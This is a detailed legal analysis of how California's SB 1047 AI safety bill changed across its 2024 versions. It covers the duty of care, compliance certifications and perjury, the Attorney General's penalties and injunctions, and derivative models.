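Removing the pass mark also made the protocol harder to check. An auditor can easily see whether a model met a result written down before training. But two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company took reasonable care in designing its tests, because that is a legal judgment as well as a technical one. An outsider could still have checked whether the company was following its own plan, though it would have been harder to judge whether the plan was good enough.

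The comparison with other developers could also have weakened the standard over time. If every company had halved its testing, each could still have said its protocol was comparable to the others. The fourth factor limited this danger because it concerned the quality of the developer's own work on risks, regardless of what competitors did. The comparison could also have raised standards, since a company that introduced a better test would have made its rivals' protocols look inferior.

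The July text required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance", which fell short of practical certainty, that a model would not create unreasonable risks. A developer could have met that standard and still produced a model that later caused a disaster. Some accounts made the duty sound stronger than it was. *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, said developers would no longer have to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not create unreasonable risks. This could be read as meaning that the earlier text required developers to guarantee their models' safety.

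The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was mostly verbal in many ordinary cases. A company with a careless protocol would have failed under either version, and one with an excellent protocol would have passed. But the amendments to the testing clause removed specific work that the developer had to do before training. Deleting "test results" would have removed that work even if the Legislature had kept the words "reasonable assurance".

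### Whether the duty only repeated tort law

Section 1714 already applies to AI companies, like everyone else. If a developer's carelessness injures someone, that person can sue without any new statute. The enrolled text referred to "the developer's duty to take reasonable care" as if readers already knew about it, since no separate clause created that duty in the same words. Calvin defended the amendment by saying that it used the most common standard in tort law, which raises the question of what the bill added.

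The main difference from Section 1714 is that the state could have enforced the bill's duty without an injured plaintiff. Section 1714 covers responsibility for injuries, so someone who hasn't been hurt generally has no claim for damages. Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General could have sued over a violation of the bill itself. The August amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the state could still have sought an injunction even if no one had been hurt.

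This matters more for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. A lawsuit after a car crash can compensate the injured driver and encourage other drivers to be careful. But after an attack that kills thousands of people, the damages could be far more than the developer can pay. Because the developer can't lose more than it has, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the harm. Enforcement before the harm has less of this problem.

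The bill would also have made some disputes easier for the state. In an injury case, a developer could argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from a criminal who misused its model, or that the criminal rather than the developer had caused the harm. Courts sometimes accept these arguments, depending largely on how foreseeable the crime was. The enrolled text expressly required precautions against misuse, so a developer sued over its protocol could not have argued that it owed no duty. It could still have disputed whether its model would materially enable the harm.

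The bill also required companies to write a plan before starting a project, publish a redacted copy and keep records of their tests, which negligence law doesn't usually require. Nobody can sue a company for negligence if it has no plan and nothing goes wrong, but under the bill, the missing plan would have been a violation whether or not anyone was hurt. These documents would also have helped injured people in ordinary lawsuits by showing what the company knew and what it had said it would do.

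The July standard might also have helped those people by shifting the burden of proof. Under California's Evidence Code, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted as a prudent person would have. Under the July text, an injured person could have argued that the protocol failed to provide reasonable assurance, leaving the company to prove that it had been careful. Under the enrolled text, proving a breach of a reasonable-care clause would already have meant proving carelessness, so the presumption would have added little. It could still have mattered for the firmer duties, such as having a protocol in the first place.

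Under both texts, the bill's duties added to existing legal obligations without replacing them, so a developer could not have avoided an ordinary negligence claim simply by showing that it had complied with SB 1047. The redundancy argument is fairly strong against the words "reasonable care" alone, since they required about as much care as section 1714 already did. It is much weaker against the bill as a whole, because section 1714 would not have let the Attorney General sue over an inadequate protocol while the model was still in training.

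## Compliance certifications and the penalty of perjury

The state would have relied mainly on developers' own reports to learn whether they were meeting their duties. From April until August, the bill required a senior officer to sign the developer's yearly report under penalty of perjury, so an officer who deliberately lied in it could have gone to jail. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty but left the contents of the report almost unchanged.

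### Who had to certify what

The California Legislature's February text provided for three kinds of filing, all addressed to the Frontier Model Division:

- a *safety certification*, in which a developer that made a positive safety determination before training explained its basis;
- a *testing certification*, in which a developer that could make the determination only after testing the finished model gave its reasons, its test methods and the results;
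- an *annual certification* of compliance from every developer without a positive safety determination, which the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign.

The testing certification was due "within 90 days and no more than 30 days after" the model went into wide use. This probably meant within 90 days of the determination, but no later than 30 days after release.

In the February version of the bill, only the safety certification had to be made under penalty of perjury. This is easy to miss in the digest, the summary by the Legislature's lawyers at the front of each version, because it leaves out that certification. The digest describes the annual certification without mentioning perjury, then says the bill would expand the scope of that crime. The statement about perjury was correct because of the safety certification.

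The 16 April version of the bill added "under penalty of perjury" to both the testing and annual certifications, which had lacked the phrase in the 8 April version. Most of the other April changes eased developers' duties, but this one extended the threat of prosecution to developers of potentially dangerous models, who would have had to certify their compliance every year.

In June, a California Assembly committee abolished the limited duty exemption, which also removed the reason for the safety and testing certifications, since both concerned whether a model qualified for it. By the 3 July version of the bill, developers would have had to make two sworn filings. One was the annual certification, required for as long as the model or a derivative they controlled was in commercial or public use. The other was a release certification, due within 30 days of first making a model available for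 such use. The Division would have published a summary of its findings from the annual reports and could have charged a fee for each certification to cover its costs.

After the amendments eliminated the Division, the enrolled text required developers to send "statements of compliance" to the Attorney General. Calvin's list of the main tasks passing to the Government Operations Agency does not include reviewing developers' reports. The Attorney General could have read the statements, but the developer's filing duty did not require anyone to publish findings from them.

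| Version | Filing | Deadline | Required signatory | Under penalty of perjury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Safety certification | On making the determination before training | None named | Yes |
| 7 February | Testing certification | Within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after release | None named | No |
| 7 February | Annual certification | Date set by the Division | Chief technology officer or above | No |
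| 16 April | The same three | Same | Same | All three |
| 3 July | Release certification | Within 30 days of first release | None named | Yes |
| 3 July | Annual certification | Date set by the Division | Chief technology officer or above | Yes |
| Enrolled | First statement | Within 30 days of first release or other qualifying use | Chief technology officer or above | No |
| Enrolled | Annual statement | Yearly | Chief technology officer or above | No |

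The enrolled text was stricter in one respect. The July version required the release certification only after a commercial or public release. Under the enrolled text, the 30 days could also start when a developer used the model for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. If a company's engineers began using a new model on 1 January to write the company's own software, the first statement would have been due by 31 January, even if the public never got access. The annual statements still depended on commercial or public use, so a model that a company kept entirely to itself might have needed only the first statement.

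### What counts as perjury

In California, a person can commit perjury without going to court or taking an oath in front of an official. Section 118 of the Penal Code also covers people who certify something under penalty of perjury when state law allows it. A prosecutor would have had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that:

- the certification contained a false statement;
- the statement was material, meaning that it could have affected the matter for which the officer submitted it;
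- the officer made it willfully and knew that it was false.

Section 118 also prevents a conviction if the only proof of falsity is one other person's testimony contradicting the defendant. A former employee's testimony alone would therefore not have been enough, and in practice prosecutors would have needed something like test records or internal messages.

Under section 126, the sentence for perjury is two, three or four years, normally served in county jail. Section 127 applies the same punishment to anyone who willfully gets another person to commit perjury, so a chief executive who knowingly pressed the chief technology officer to sign a false certification could also have faced charges.

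An honest mistake isn't perjury, because perjury requires knowing that the statement is false. In the earlier example, a model passed its biological weapons tests and later gave instructions for making a pathogen. An officer who had certified those test results would have told the truth, even though the tests missed the danger. But if the company's staff had found the weakness and told the officer before the officer signed, certifying that they had found nothing would have been a lie.

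Under section 125, however, an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true is equivalent to a statement the person knows to be false. An officer who certified without qualification that the company met every requirement, without having checked, might therefore have faced a perjury charge. The officer would still have had to act willfully, and could have reduced the risk by writing "to the best of my knowledge" and describing what the company had checked. But the Division would have set the format of the July certification, and might have chosen one that left little room for such qualifications.

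### The claim that developers could go to jail for mistakes

Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, organised a letter against the bill in June. More than 140 technology companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter claimed that software developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports. Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) shows that the claim rested on the penalty of perjury.

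Wiener called the jail claim "categorically false". On 1 July he published a letter answering Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was also campaigning against the bill. He wrote that good-faith mistakes, incorrect predictions about a model's performance and harms that resulted from a model were not perjury. Criminal liability was limited to people who intentionally lied to the government. The argument had become bitter by then, and a few days later Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated how "toxic" the division was.

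Wiener was right about the law. Failing to anticipate misuse is not a false statement, so it would not have been perjury, and no version of the bill made it a crime. A developer that missed an obvious danger might have owed a civil penalty.

The objection seems more understandable when applied to the safety certification, because swearing to a forecast is uncomfortable. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes the bill as requiring developers to state under penalty of perjury, before any training, whether a model could reasonably have hazardous capabilities. Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, said this was impossible to account for. However, developers had to certify the basis for their conclusion, so an honest account of weak evidence would not have been perjury. From April, they could also avoid the certification by not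 seeking an exemption.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a more careful argument in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm agreed that he was "generally correct" that perjury required purposeful conduct, but pointed out that the legal standard was willfulness. The distinction made little difference, because section 118 separately requires the person to know that the statement is false.

The firm's main concern was that officers would have to judge which risks to mention and how to describe them. It thought they could be prosecuted for leaving out "some dire consequence" even if it was very unlikely. Omitting a remote risk would not normally make a certification false, but omitting a failed test might, if the officer implied that every test had gone well. Stating an opinion would have been a lie only if the officer did not hold it, so an officer who believed that a risk was low could have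 said so truthfully even if most experts disagreed.

Certifying compliance was harder than certifying a test result, because an officer who certified compliance with the July text was partly giving a legal opinion on what counted as reasonable assurance and unreasonable risk. A conviction over an honest opinion seems very unlikely, but an officer could still worry about an investigation, especially after a disaster, when prosecutors would be looking for someone to blame. Andreessen Horowitz's objection is strongest on this point.

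The letter also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every imaginable risk, which would make the reports less useful. It cited research on financial disclosures in which more disclosure, above a certain volume, was associated with worse decisions by analysts. Reports under SB 1047 could have had a similar problem, but listing too many risks could also have hurt a company. If it wrote that its model might enable a mass-casualty attack and then kept offering the model to the public, the Attorney General could have used the report as evidence that the risk was unreasonable. Removing the perjury clause would have reduced the incentive to pad the report, but a company worried about civil lawsuits would still have had some reason to do so.

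Andreessen Horowitz also complained that developers would have to swear to the risks of their products before putting them on the market. That described the old safety certification, but the firm was discussing the July text. Under that text, the release certification was due after release, and the annual certification applied to models already in commercial or public use.

The firm wrote that, to its knowledge, software developers had never had to make such a certification. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has a similar rule for public companies' finances. Chief executives and chief financial officers must personally certify financial reports, and they can go to prison for certifying one that they know breaks the rules. But accountants have established standards for financial statements, and nobody had comparable standards for measuring catastrophic AI risk in 2024, so an AI developer's officer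 could have been less sure what a truthful and complete report should contain.

### What the reports had to contain

Under the 16 April version of the bill, the annual certification had to cover the model's possible hazardous capabilities and the results of testing. It also had to assess the risk that following the safety and security protocol would not prevent harm. The Division could have asked for other useful information.

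The July version kept the first two items but replaced hazardous capabilities with critical harms, and it dropped the Division's power to add to the list. It also required a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer had read, any testing done to support the certification, and contact details for outsiders the company had relied on.

This description could have been important in a perjury case, where the hardest thing to prove is usually what the defendant knew. An officer who had listed an alarming test report among the materials reviewed could hardly have claimed later not to know about it. The description would also have helped an honest officer by showing how carefully the company had checked.

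The August changes to the contents were small:

| Item | 3 July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Critical harms | Their nature and magnitude | An *assessment* of their nature and magnitude |
| Results of the pre-release assessment | Required | Required |
| Risk that the protocol is not enough | Assessment required | Assessment required |
| How the officer verified compliance | Description required | Description required |
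| Latest audit report | Part of the certification | Sent to the Attorney General separately, with redactions |

The word "assessment" made it a little clearer that the officer was giving a judgment about possible harms. The enrolled text also applied these requirements, and the rule about who had to sign, to the first statement. The July text had required only a "certification of compliance" after release, and did not list its contents or specify who had to sign it. After August, a developer's first report would therefore have been more detailed, though no longer made under penalty of perjury.

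Andreessen Horowitz had warned that competitors could use California's Public Records Act to obtain confidential information from developers' reports. The enrolled text exempted protocols and audit reports from that law, but not statements of compliance. The Act's general exceptions might have protected trade secrets in a statement, but a journalist or rival could otherwise have requested a copy from the Attorney General, which would have given companies a reason to keep the statements vague.

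### What a false statement would have cost

Calvin's summary says that the amended bill imposed "no new criminal liability" and that the statements conformed with existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency. It doesn't name that law. The best match is section 115 of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false or forged instrument for filing in a public office, if the law would allow the office to file a genuine one. The sentence is 16 months, two years or three years. (California's False Claims Act fits less well, because it mainly concerns claims for public money.)

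Courts have not limited the term "instrument" in section 115 to property documents. In *People v. Powers* (2004), a California appeals court applied the section to false fishing records that state law required a boat operator to file. A mandatory report to the Attorney General looks fairly similar. The enrolled text also preserved other laws, so an officer who knowingly lied in a compliance report might still have faced prison after the August amendments. But prosecutors often use section 115 for false property deeds, so a defendant might have argued that a compliance report was not an "instrument". The prosecution would have had to win that argument, which it could have avoided with a perjury charge.

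The civil consequences shrank more. The enrolled text did not expressly forbid a developer to lie in its statement of compliance. Like the July text, it prohibited false or materially misleading statements about the developer's safety and security protocol only if they violated state competition law or another state law.

The Attorney General could have argued that a developer that filed a false assessment had not filed the statement the bill required. That would probably have been a violation, but the amendments had added a harm condition to the main civil penalty, so the developer would usually have avoided that penalty if its model had hurt nobody. The state might then have used California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation.

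Suppose a company spent $150 million on computing power for a model, and its chief technology officer knowingly filed a false annual report in 2026. Nobody was hurt, and the model posed no imminent threat.

| Possible consequence | 3 July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Prison or jail for the officer | Two to four years for perjury | 16 months to three years, if section 115 applied |
| The bill's main penalty for a first violation | Up to $15 million | None |
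| Unfair Competition Law penalty | Up to $2,500 per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation |

If the lie had concealed a danger that later injured people, the $15 million penalty could have applied under the enrolled text too. The state would have had to connect the injury to the false report, so it might have found it easier to sue the company for releasing an unreasonably risky model. The report would then have been evidence that the company knew about the danger.

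The bill had included civil penalties alongside the perjury clause since February, so some press reports were misleading when they said that the August amendments replaced the penalty of perjury with civil penalties. The amendments made the main civil penalty harder to use. Calvin's summary lists the end of the perjury clause and the limit on civil penalties as separate changes, and both weakened the legal consequences of lying.

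The amendments did add a civil penalty for dishonesty by outside auditors. The enrolled text prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report, and penalties for related violations could have reached $10 million in total even if nobody was harmed. The penalty clause seems to contain a numbering mistake, since it specifically cites the paragraph on publishing audit reports, but the ban on misrepresentation is in the next paragraph. A lying auditor would still have been liable, because the clause also covered intentional breaches of the other audit rules. An auditor who lied about a company's compliance could thus have owed the state a large penalty, while a company whose own officer told the same lie would have owed little or nothing under the bill.

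Wiener's later bill on frontier models, SB 53, addressed the problem more directly by prohibiting false or misleading statements. A California Assembly analysis describes amendments that exempted statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption would have protected the honest officer at the centre of the 2024 argument without requiring anyone to know perjury law.

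## When the Attorney General could sue

From February to September, the bill would have let the Attorney General sue a developer that broke its rules without hurting anyone, but amendments changed what the state could ask a court for. Under the July version, the state could have asked for a large civil penalty, but could have asked for an order to stop only if the model had already done harm or posed an imminent risk. After the August amendments, the state could have asked for the order straight away, but would usually have had to wait for harm or imminent danger before asking for the penalty.

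### From a duty to sue to a choice

Under the February text, an Attorney General with "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was violating the law "shall commence" a civil action. Read literally, this required a lawsuit even over a trivial violation, such as a developer sending the Frontier Model Division a revised protocol one day late. Courts rarely force prosecutors to bring cases, but companies had some reason to worry about lawsuits over small mistakes.

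The 16 April print changed both parts of the sentence, so that the Attorney General "may" sue if the Attorney General "finds" a violation. A finding suggests a conclusion reached after an investigation, whereas reasonable cause, the earlier standard, means a suspicion with some evidence behind it. The change might have given developers an extra defence, since they could have argued that the Attorney General had sued without making a proper finding. It didn't make cases harder to prove, because the state always had to prove the violation in court.

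The 3 July print removed that defence. It listed the unlawful acts, including a developer's failure to meet any of its main duties, and let the Attorney General enforce "any provision" of the new law without a preliminary finding. The simpler enrolled text lets the Attorney General sue "for a violation". Suing remained optional in both versions.

### The size of the penalty

From February to September, penalties stayed capped at 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, but the cost used to calculate those caps changed. In February and April, it was the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. By 20 June, it was the cost of the computing power used to train the model, based on average cloud prices at the time.

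The newer base was usually smaller, because development costs can also include data, failed experiments and earlier test models. If a company spent $200 million on computing power for a model and another $100 million on those other items, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have fallen from $30 million to $20 million. The newer base was also easier to calculate, since a court only had to multiply the amount of computing by a market price, without going through the company's accounts. The penalty would have been based on the cloud price even if a company owned its chips and paid much less. If the same training run cost such a company only $120 million, a $20 million penalty would have been about 17 percent of what it spent.

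The bill did not define a "subsequent" violation. The state could have argued that a company that ignored its protocol and skipped the assessment before release had committed two violations, which would have raised the maximum penalty in this example to $80 million (10 percent of $200 million for the first violation plus 30 percent for the second). The company would have answered that the higher rate applied only to developers that broke the law again after losing a case.

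By 20 June, amendments had also delayed the penalty, so a court could not impose it for violations before 1 January 2026. The same date applied to orders to delete a model. Before that date, a court could order a full shutdown only if the model presented an imminent threat. Courts also could not award damages for violations before July 2025. The July version of the bill kept the delay for penalties but dropped the other delays. A bill signed in September 2024 would normally have taken effect on 1 January 2025, so under the July and enrolled texts the state could have sought injunctions and damages a year before it could seek the main penalty.

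By September, the bill set separate penalties for other violations. The July print had no separate amount for operators of computing clusters, so a cloud company that failed to check a customer's identity might have owed 10 percent of the cost of training the customer's model. The enrolled text capped penalties for cloud companies at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones, and $10 million in total for related violations. A developer that retaliated against a whistleblower could have owed the Labor Code penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. The state could have collected these smaller penalties, and those for auditors, even if nobody had suffered the kind of harm that the main penalty required.

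The Attorney General could also have asked for damages and attorney's fees. Until July, the bill allowed damages "to persons aggrieved" (the victims). The July and enrolled versions mentioned only "monetary damages", so it is unclear whether the Attorney General could have collected them for victims or only for losses to the state. Those two versions also allowed punitive damages under section 3294 of the Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

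### Which remedies needed harm first

Under the February version of the bill, a court could have granted "preventive relief", including injunctions and orders to delete the model, only in response to harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The bill did not apply this condition to the penalty or to orders for a full shutdown, which were listed in a separate paragraph. Read literally, it would have let a court order a shutdown, but not a deletion, before there was any harm or imminent danger.

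This may have been an accident. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes the March version in two different ways. Its summary applies the harm condition to damages and shutdown orders as well, while its later discussion applies the condition only to preventive relief, as the text did. The July rewrite settled the matter by placing modification, shutdown and deletion together under "injunctive or declaratory relief" and applying the condition to all of them. (Declaratory relief is a court's formal statement of who is right about the law, without an order to do anything.)

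| | 7 February | 20 June | 3 July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to sue | Required on reasonable cause | Optional after a finding | Optional | Optional |
| Main civil penalty | No harm needed | No harm needed | No harm needed | Harm or imminent risk |
| Injunction | Harm or imminent risk | Harm or imminent risk | Harm or imminent risk | No condition |
| Order for full shutdown | No express condition | No express condition from 2026 | Harm or imminent risk | Not named |
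| Order for deletion | Harm or imminent risk | Harm or imminent risk, from 2026 | Harm or imminent risk | Not named |
| Base of the main penalty | Development cost, excluding labor | Computing cost | Computing cost | Computing cost |

February's text required only "harm", but by 20 June the harm had to be death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft of property. The July text added "misappropriation" of property. The harm didn't have to be nearly as severe as a critical harm, so one broken arm or one emptied bank account could have met this requirement.

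Under the July version, once a model had injured someone, a court could have ordered changes to it over any violation, even one unrelated to the injury. The enrolled text required the violation to have caused the harm. Suppose a company skips a test for help with cyberattacks, and a criminal then uses the model to steal $40,000 from a small business. The theft would have qualified as harm under the bill, but the state would also have had to show that the test would probably have revealed the weakness and that fixing it would have prevented the theft. If the state succeeded, the maximum penalty for a model with $200 million of computing would have been $20 million, or 500 times the loss.

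Theft of the model itself might also have counted as theft of property. The bill elsewhere uses "theft" and "misappropriation" for the loss of model weights, which can be a valuable trade secret. If a developer neglected the required security and hackers copied the weights, the state could have argued that the violation had caused a theft of property, even though the victim was the developer. No court has considered this reading, but it would have allowed a penalty for one of the most dangerous kinds of failure before anyone outside the company was hurt.

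### An ignored protocol with no victims

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power for a covered model in 2026. It writes a good protocol, then ignores it to release the model sooner. Nobody gets hurt, and there is no sign of imminent danger.

Under the July text, the state could have sought up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one. The bill would not have let the state obtain an injunction, so a company could have paid and kept its model on the market.

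The state might have been able to avoid the July condition by using a violation of SB 1047 as the basis for an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law allows the Attorney General to seek an injunction against any unlawful business practice, and the July text preserved other laws. The company would have replied that the Legislature had deliberately ruled out injunctions before harm occurred, and a court could well have agreed.

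Under the enrolled text, the main penalty would have been zero. The state could instead have asked a judge to order the company to follow its protocol and keep the model off the market until it had finished the tests. Such an order might have protected the public better than a $20 million penalty, which wouldn't have made an untested model any safer.

But in *People v. Toomey* (1984), a California appeals court held that an injunction does not apply to completed wrongs unless they will probably recur. If the company started following its protocol as soon as the Attorney General's office called, a judge might have had nothing left to order. The company could then have ignored the rules until the state noticed, then complied and paid no penalty under the bill. It might still have owed up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each day as a violation, a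 full year of violations would have cost up to $912,500, less than 5 percent of the July maximum.

The enrolled text also set no special penalty for disobeying an injunction. Under California's general contempt-of-court rules, a judge can impose a fine of up to $1,000 and five days in jail for each act of disobedience, and can jail people until they comply. The fine is trivial for an AI developer, though executives would probably have taken jail more seriously.

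### How hard an injunction would have been to get

Calvin described the August change as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing law. He said California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar was "high but reachable when truly necessary". By his account, removing the harm condition changed little because the courts would have applied a similar one anyway.

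That is a fair description of many private lawsuits. A company that asks for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case is going on, normally has to show that it is likely to win and that it would suffer more without the order than its opponent would suffer with it. The rule is more favourable to public authorities. The leading case is *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), in which a county tried to stop a waste company from accepting kinds of waste that, according to the county, its permit did not allow. The California Supreme Court set out a test with two steps:

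1. If a law specifically provides for injunctions and the government shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.
2. If the defendant shows that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, the presumption ends. The court then compares the actual harm to each side and considers how certain the government is to win.

The court reasoned that when a legislature bans an activity and authorises injunctions against it, it has already decided that the activity harms the public. The enrolled text of SB 1047 expressly authorised injunctions, so the presumption would very likely have applied. The Attorney General would not have had to begin by proving that ignoring the protocol threatened irreparable injury.

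Courts have applied this rule to technology companies. The Attorney General and three city attorneys won a preliminary injunction against Uber and Lyft for classifying their drivers as independent contractors. In *People v. Uber Technologies* (2020), an appeals court used the rule to uphold the injunction, despite the companies' argument that they would have to restructure their businesses to comply.

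California also exempts the state from the bond that a private plaintiff usually has to post to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A developer might therefore have had no way to recover three months of sales lost to a mistaken order, though it could have cited that risk to argue that its harm would be irreparable.

Calvin's claim is therefore wrong about the state's lawsuits in general, but closer to the truth for drastic orders. An order to carry out a promised test would have put little burden on a developer, so the developer would have had trouble rebutting the presumption. An order to switch off a model that thousands of businesses use would clearly cause serious harm, and the state would then have had to show that the danger was real. Judges would also have been reluctant to order deletion before a full trial, because nobody can undo it. In California,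 an appeal automatically suspends an order that forces a party to change the existing situation, but generally not one that only forbids something. A developer could therefore probably have delayed a deletion by appealing, while a ban on a new release would have stayed in force.

The enrolled text no longer mentioned shutdown or deletion orders, but it still allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A developer could have argued that the Legislature removed both orders because it meant to rule them out. The state could have answered that the general words were broad enough to include them, and Calvin wrote only that the bill no longer "explicitly" named them. The dispute might not have mattered much for shutdown, because an injunction enforcing the ban on unreasonably risky releases would have kept the public from using the model. Deletion was harder to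 connect to any specific duty, so the change probably protected developers more against deletion than against shutdown.

### What "imminent" could mean

Under the enrolled text, whether a developer could owe the main penalty before anyone was hurt depended largely on the meaning of "imminent." The bill didn't define the word, and courts have interpreted it very differently in other areas of law.

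In *In re Christian S.* (1994), the California Supreme Court held that under criminal law, a person claiming self-defence must fear a danger that needs an instant response. Fear of future harm is not enough, however likely the harm may be. If courts had applied this standard to SB 1047, the state could have asked for a penalty only when an attack was about to happen or a model was already out of control.

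Environmental law interprets "imminent" more flexibly. A federal statute on hazardous waste allows lawsuits over an "imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Price v. United States Navy* (1994), a federal appeals court explained that the harm doesn't have to be immediate as long as the risk is already present. Buried chemicals can create an imminent danger even if they take years to make anyone sick. This seems the better comparison, because SB 1047 also dealt with public safety and its text referred to an imminent *risk*. A model that gives the public working instructions for making a pathogen creates a risk now, even if nobody has used them.

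The two readings would have given different results in practice:

| Situation | Strict reading | Flexible reading |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model without a protocol and has not released it | No penalty | Probably no penalty |
| The public can get dangerous instructions from a released model, but nobody is known to have used them | Probably no penalty | Penalty possible |
| A group that is planning an attack has stolen the weights | Penalty possible | Penalty possible |

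The phrase "imminent risk or threat to public safety" is also ambiguous. If "imminent" applied only to "risk", any violation that was a "threat to public safety" would have met the condition, making it much weaker. Courts would probably have rejected this reading, because they usually apply an adjective at the start of a short list to everything in it, and the August amendments were meant to limit penalties.

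Under any reading of the bill, penalties would have been hardest to get early in a model's development. A developer that began training without a protocol would have been in violation from the first day, but a court could hardly have found an imminent threat when the model could not yet do anything. The August amendments therefore removed most of the threat of penalties behind the duties that applied before training, and the state would have had to rely on injunctions to enforce them.

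### The claim that the state had to wait for a disaster

Some accounts of the amended bill suggest that the Attorney General could act only after a catastrophe. A blog post from late August, *What is California's SB-1047?* (2024), describes the bill as letting the Attorney General sue AI companies "for any major harm caused by their technologies".

Under the enrolled text, the state could have sued for an injunction without showing any harm. The main penalty required only an ordinary injury, property damage, theft or an imminent risk. Even after a major harm, the state would have had to prove that the developer violated the bill. A developer that took reasonable care and met all its other duties would have owed nothing under the bill if a terrorist still found a way to misuse its model.

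The misunderstanding probably comes from confusing penalties with lawsuits. A reader of Calvin's summary who stops at the limit on civil penalties could easily conclude that the state had no power to act before harm occurred, although the summary discusses injunctions two paragraphs later. The August text limited enforcement before harm much less than Anthropic had requested.

### Should penalties come before harm?

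The case for early penalties starts from the limit on what a developer can lose, which economists call the judgment-proof problem after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could spend $50 million on a precaution that reduces the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. For society, the precaution is worth

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million,

so the company should take it. But the company can lose only its own $10 billion, so for its owners the precaution is worth

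0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million,

and they would rather take the risk.

A penalty before harm gives the company a reason to take the precaution, while one that applies only after the catastrophe doesn't help because the company is already bankrupt. If skipping the precaution violates the bill and the state has a 50 percent chance of finding out, the July penalty for the model with $200 million of computing adds an expected cost of up to $10 million. Including the possible loss of the company, the total expected cost is $20 million, still less than the $50 million price of the precaution. With $1 billion of computing, the maximum penalty rises to $100 million and the total expected cost to $60 million, which makes the precaution worthwhile. The July penalty would therefore have reduced the incentive to skip the precaution for the first covered models without eliminating it, and would have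 worked better as models became more expensive.

The argument is weaker for the richest developers. Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024 and could have paid for a $100 billion disaster. A rich company could try to protect itself by putting its model in a small subsidiary, but the bill would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. The July print would also have voided contracts that shifted liability for violations to customers in exchange for access to a developer's products.

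Under the enrolled text, the main penalty would have been most useful for moderate harms. A $20 million penalty for a violation that injured one person would have mattered to almost any developer, but it would have added almost nothing to the damages after a mass-casualty attack. Smaller injuries can be warnings of larger ones, so the penalty could still have helped prevent larger harms, but only if a small injury happened first.

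The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes a more general warning from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that waiting for "concrete harms" before regulating frontier AI would almost certainly mean acting too late. This supports having rules and a way to enforce them before a disaster, but it doesn't settle whether to enforce them through penalties or injunctions.

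The main objection to penalties before an accident is that they can punish a company for a disagreement between experts, because the court has to judge a prediction instead of studying what went wrong. Two careful laboratories might have chosen different tests, and one could have owed $20 million because a judge preferred the other's approach. In the same analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that uncertainty about which standards applied would discourage innovation, and that California should let the federal AI Safety Institute finish its work first. Calvin said the August limit answered concerns about "premature enforcement".

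Early penalties could also have led companies to write weaker protocols. If a company can owe millions for failing to follow its own plan, it has a reason to promise as little as possible. Under the bill's standard of care, an unusually weak protocol would have been evidence against the company, which would have reduced this incentive but not removed it.

An injunction is fairer than a penalty when experts disagree, because a company that loses has to change its testing or delay a release but doesn't have to pay for an honest judgment. The August reversal makes sense for such cases but is much harder to defend for plain violations. Whether a company wrote a protocol, ran the tests it had promised or reported a safety incident within 72 hours is a factual question that a developer can answer without predicting the future. The Legislature could have kept early penalties for those duties and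 required harm only where the dispute was about the quality of a company's safety work. Instead, the enrolled text applied the same condition to both kinds of case, even when a company had run no tests at all.

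## When fine-tuning makes someone a developer

Most of SB 1047's duties, and the largest penalties for breaking them, applied to developers. If a company trains a model from scratch and keeps it on its own servers, there is little doubt that the company is the developer. It is harder to decide who counts as the developer of an open model, because anyone can download the weights and train them further. If a stranger turns a harmless open model into a dangerous one, a law could hold the stranger, the company that published the model, or both responsible. The bill's rule for these cases changed several times between February and August.

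### The February definitions

SB 1047's February text defined a developer as a person that "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model. The definition excluded computing clusters, infrastructure platforms, application developers who used someone else's model, and end users. A *derivative model* was a modified or unmodified copy of another model, or a combination of a model with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model was excluded from the definition of a derivative model.

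The main duties applied only to covered models that were not derivatives, so someone who modified an existing model had none of them. The original developer had to consider other people's modifications, because the restriction on starting training also covered the risk that someone would use a derivative of its model to cause a critical harm.

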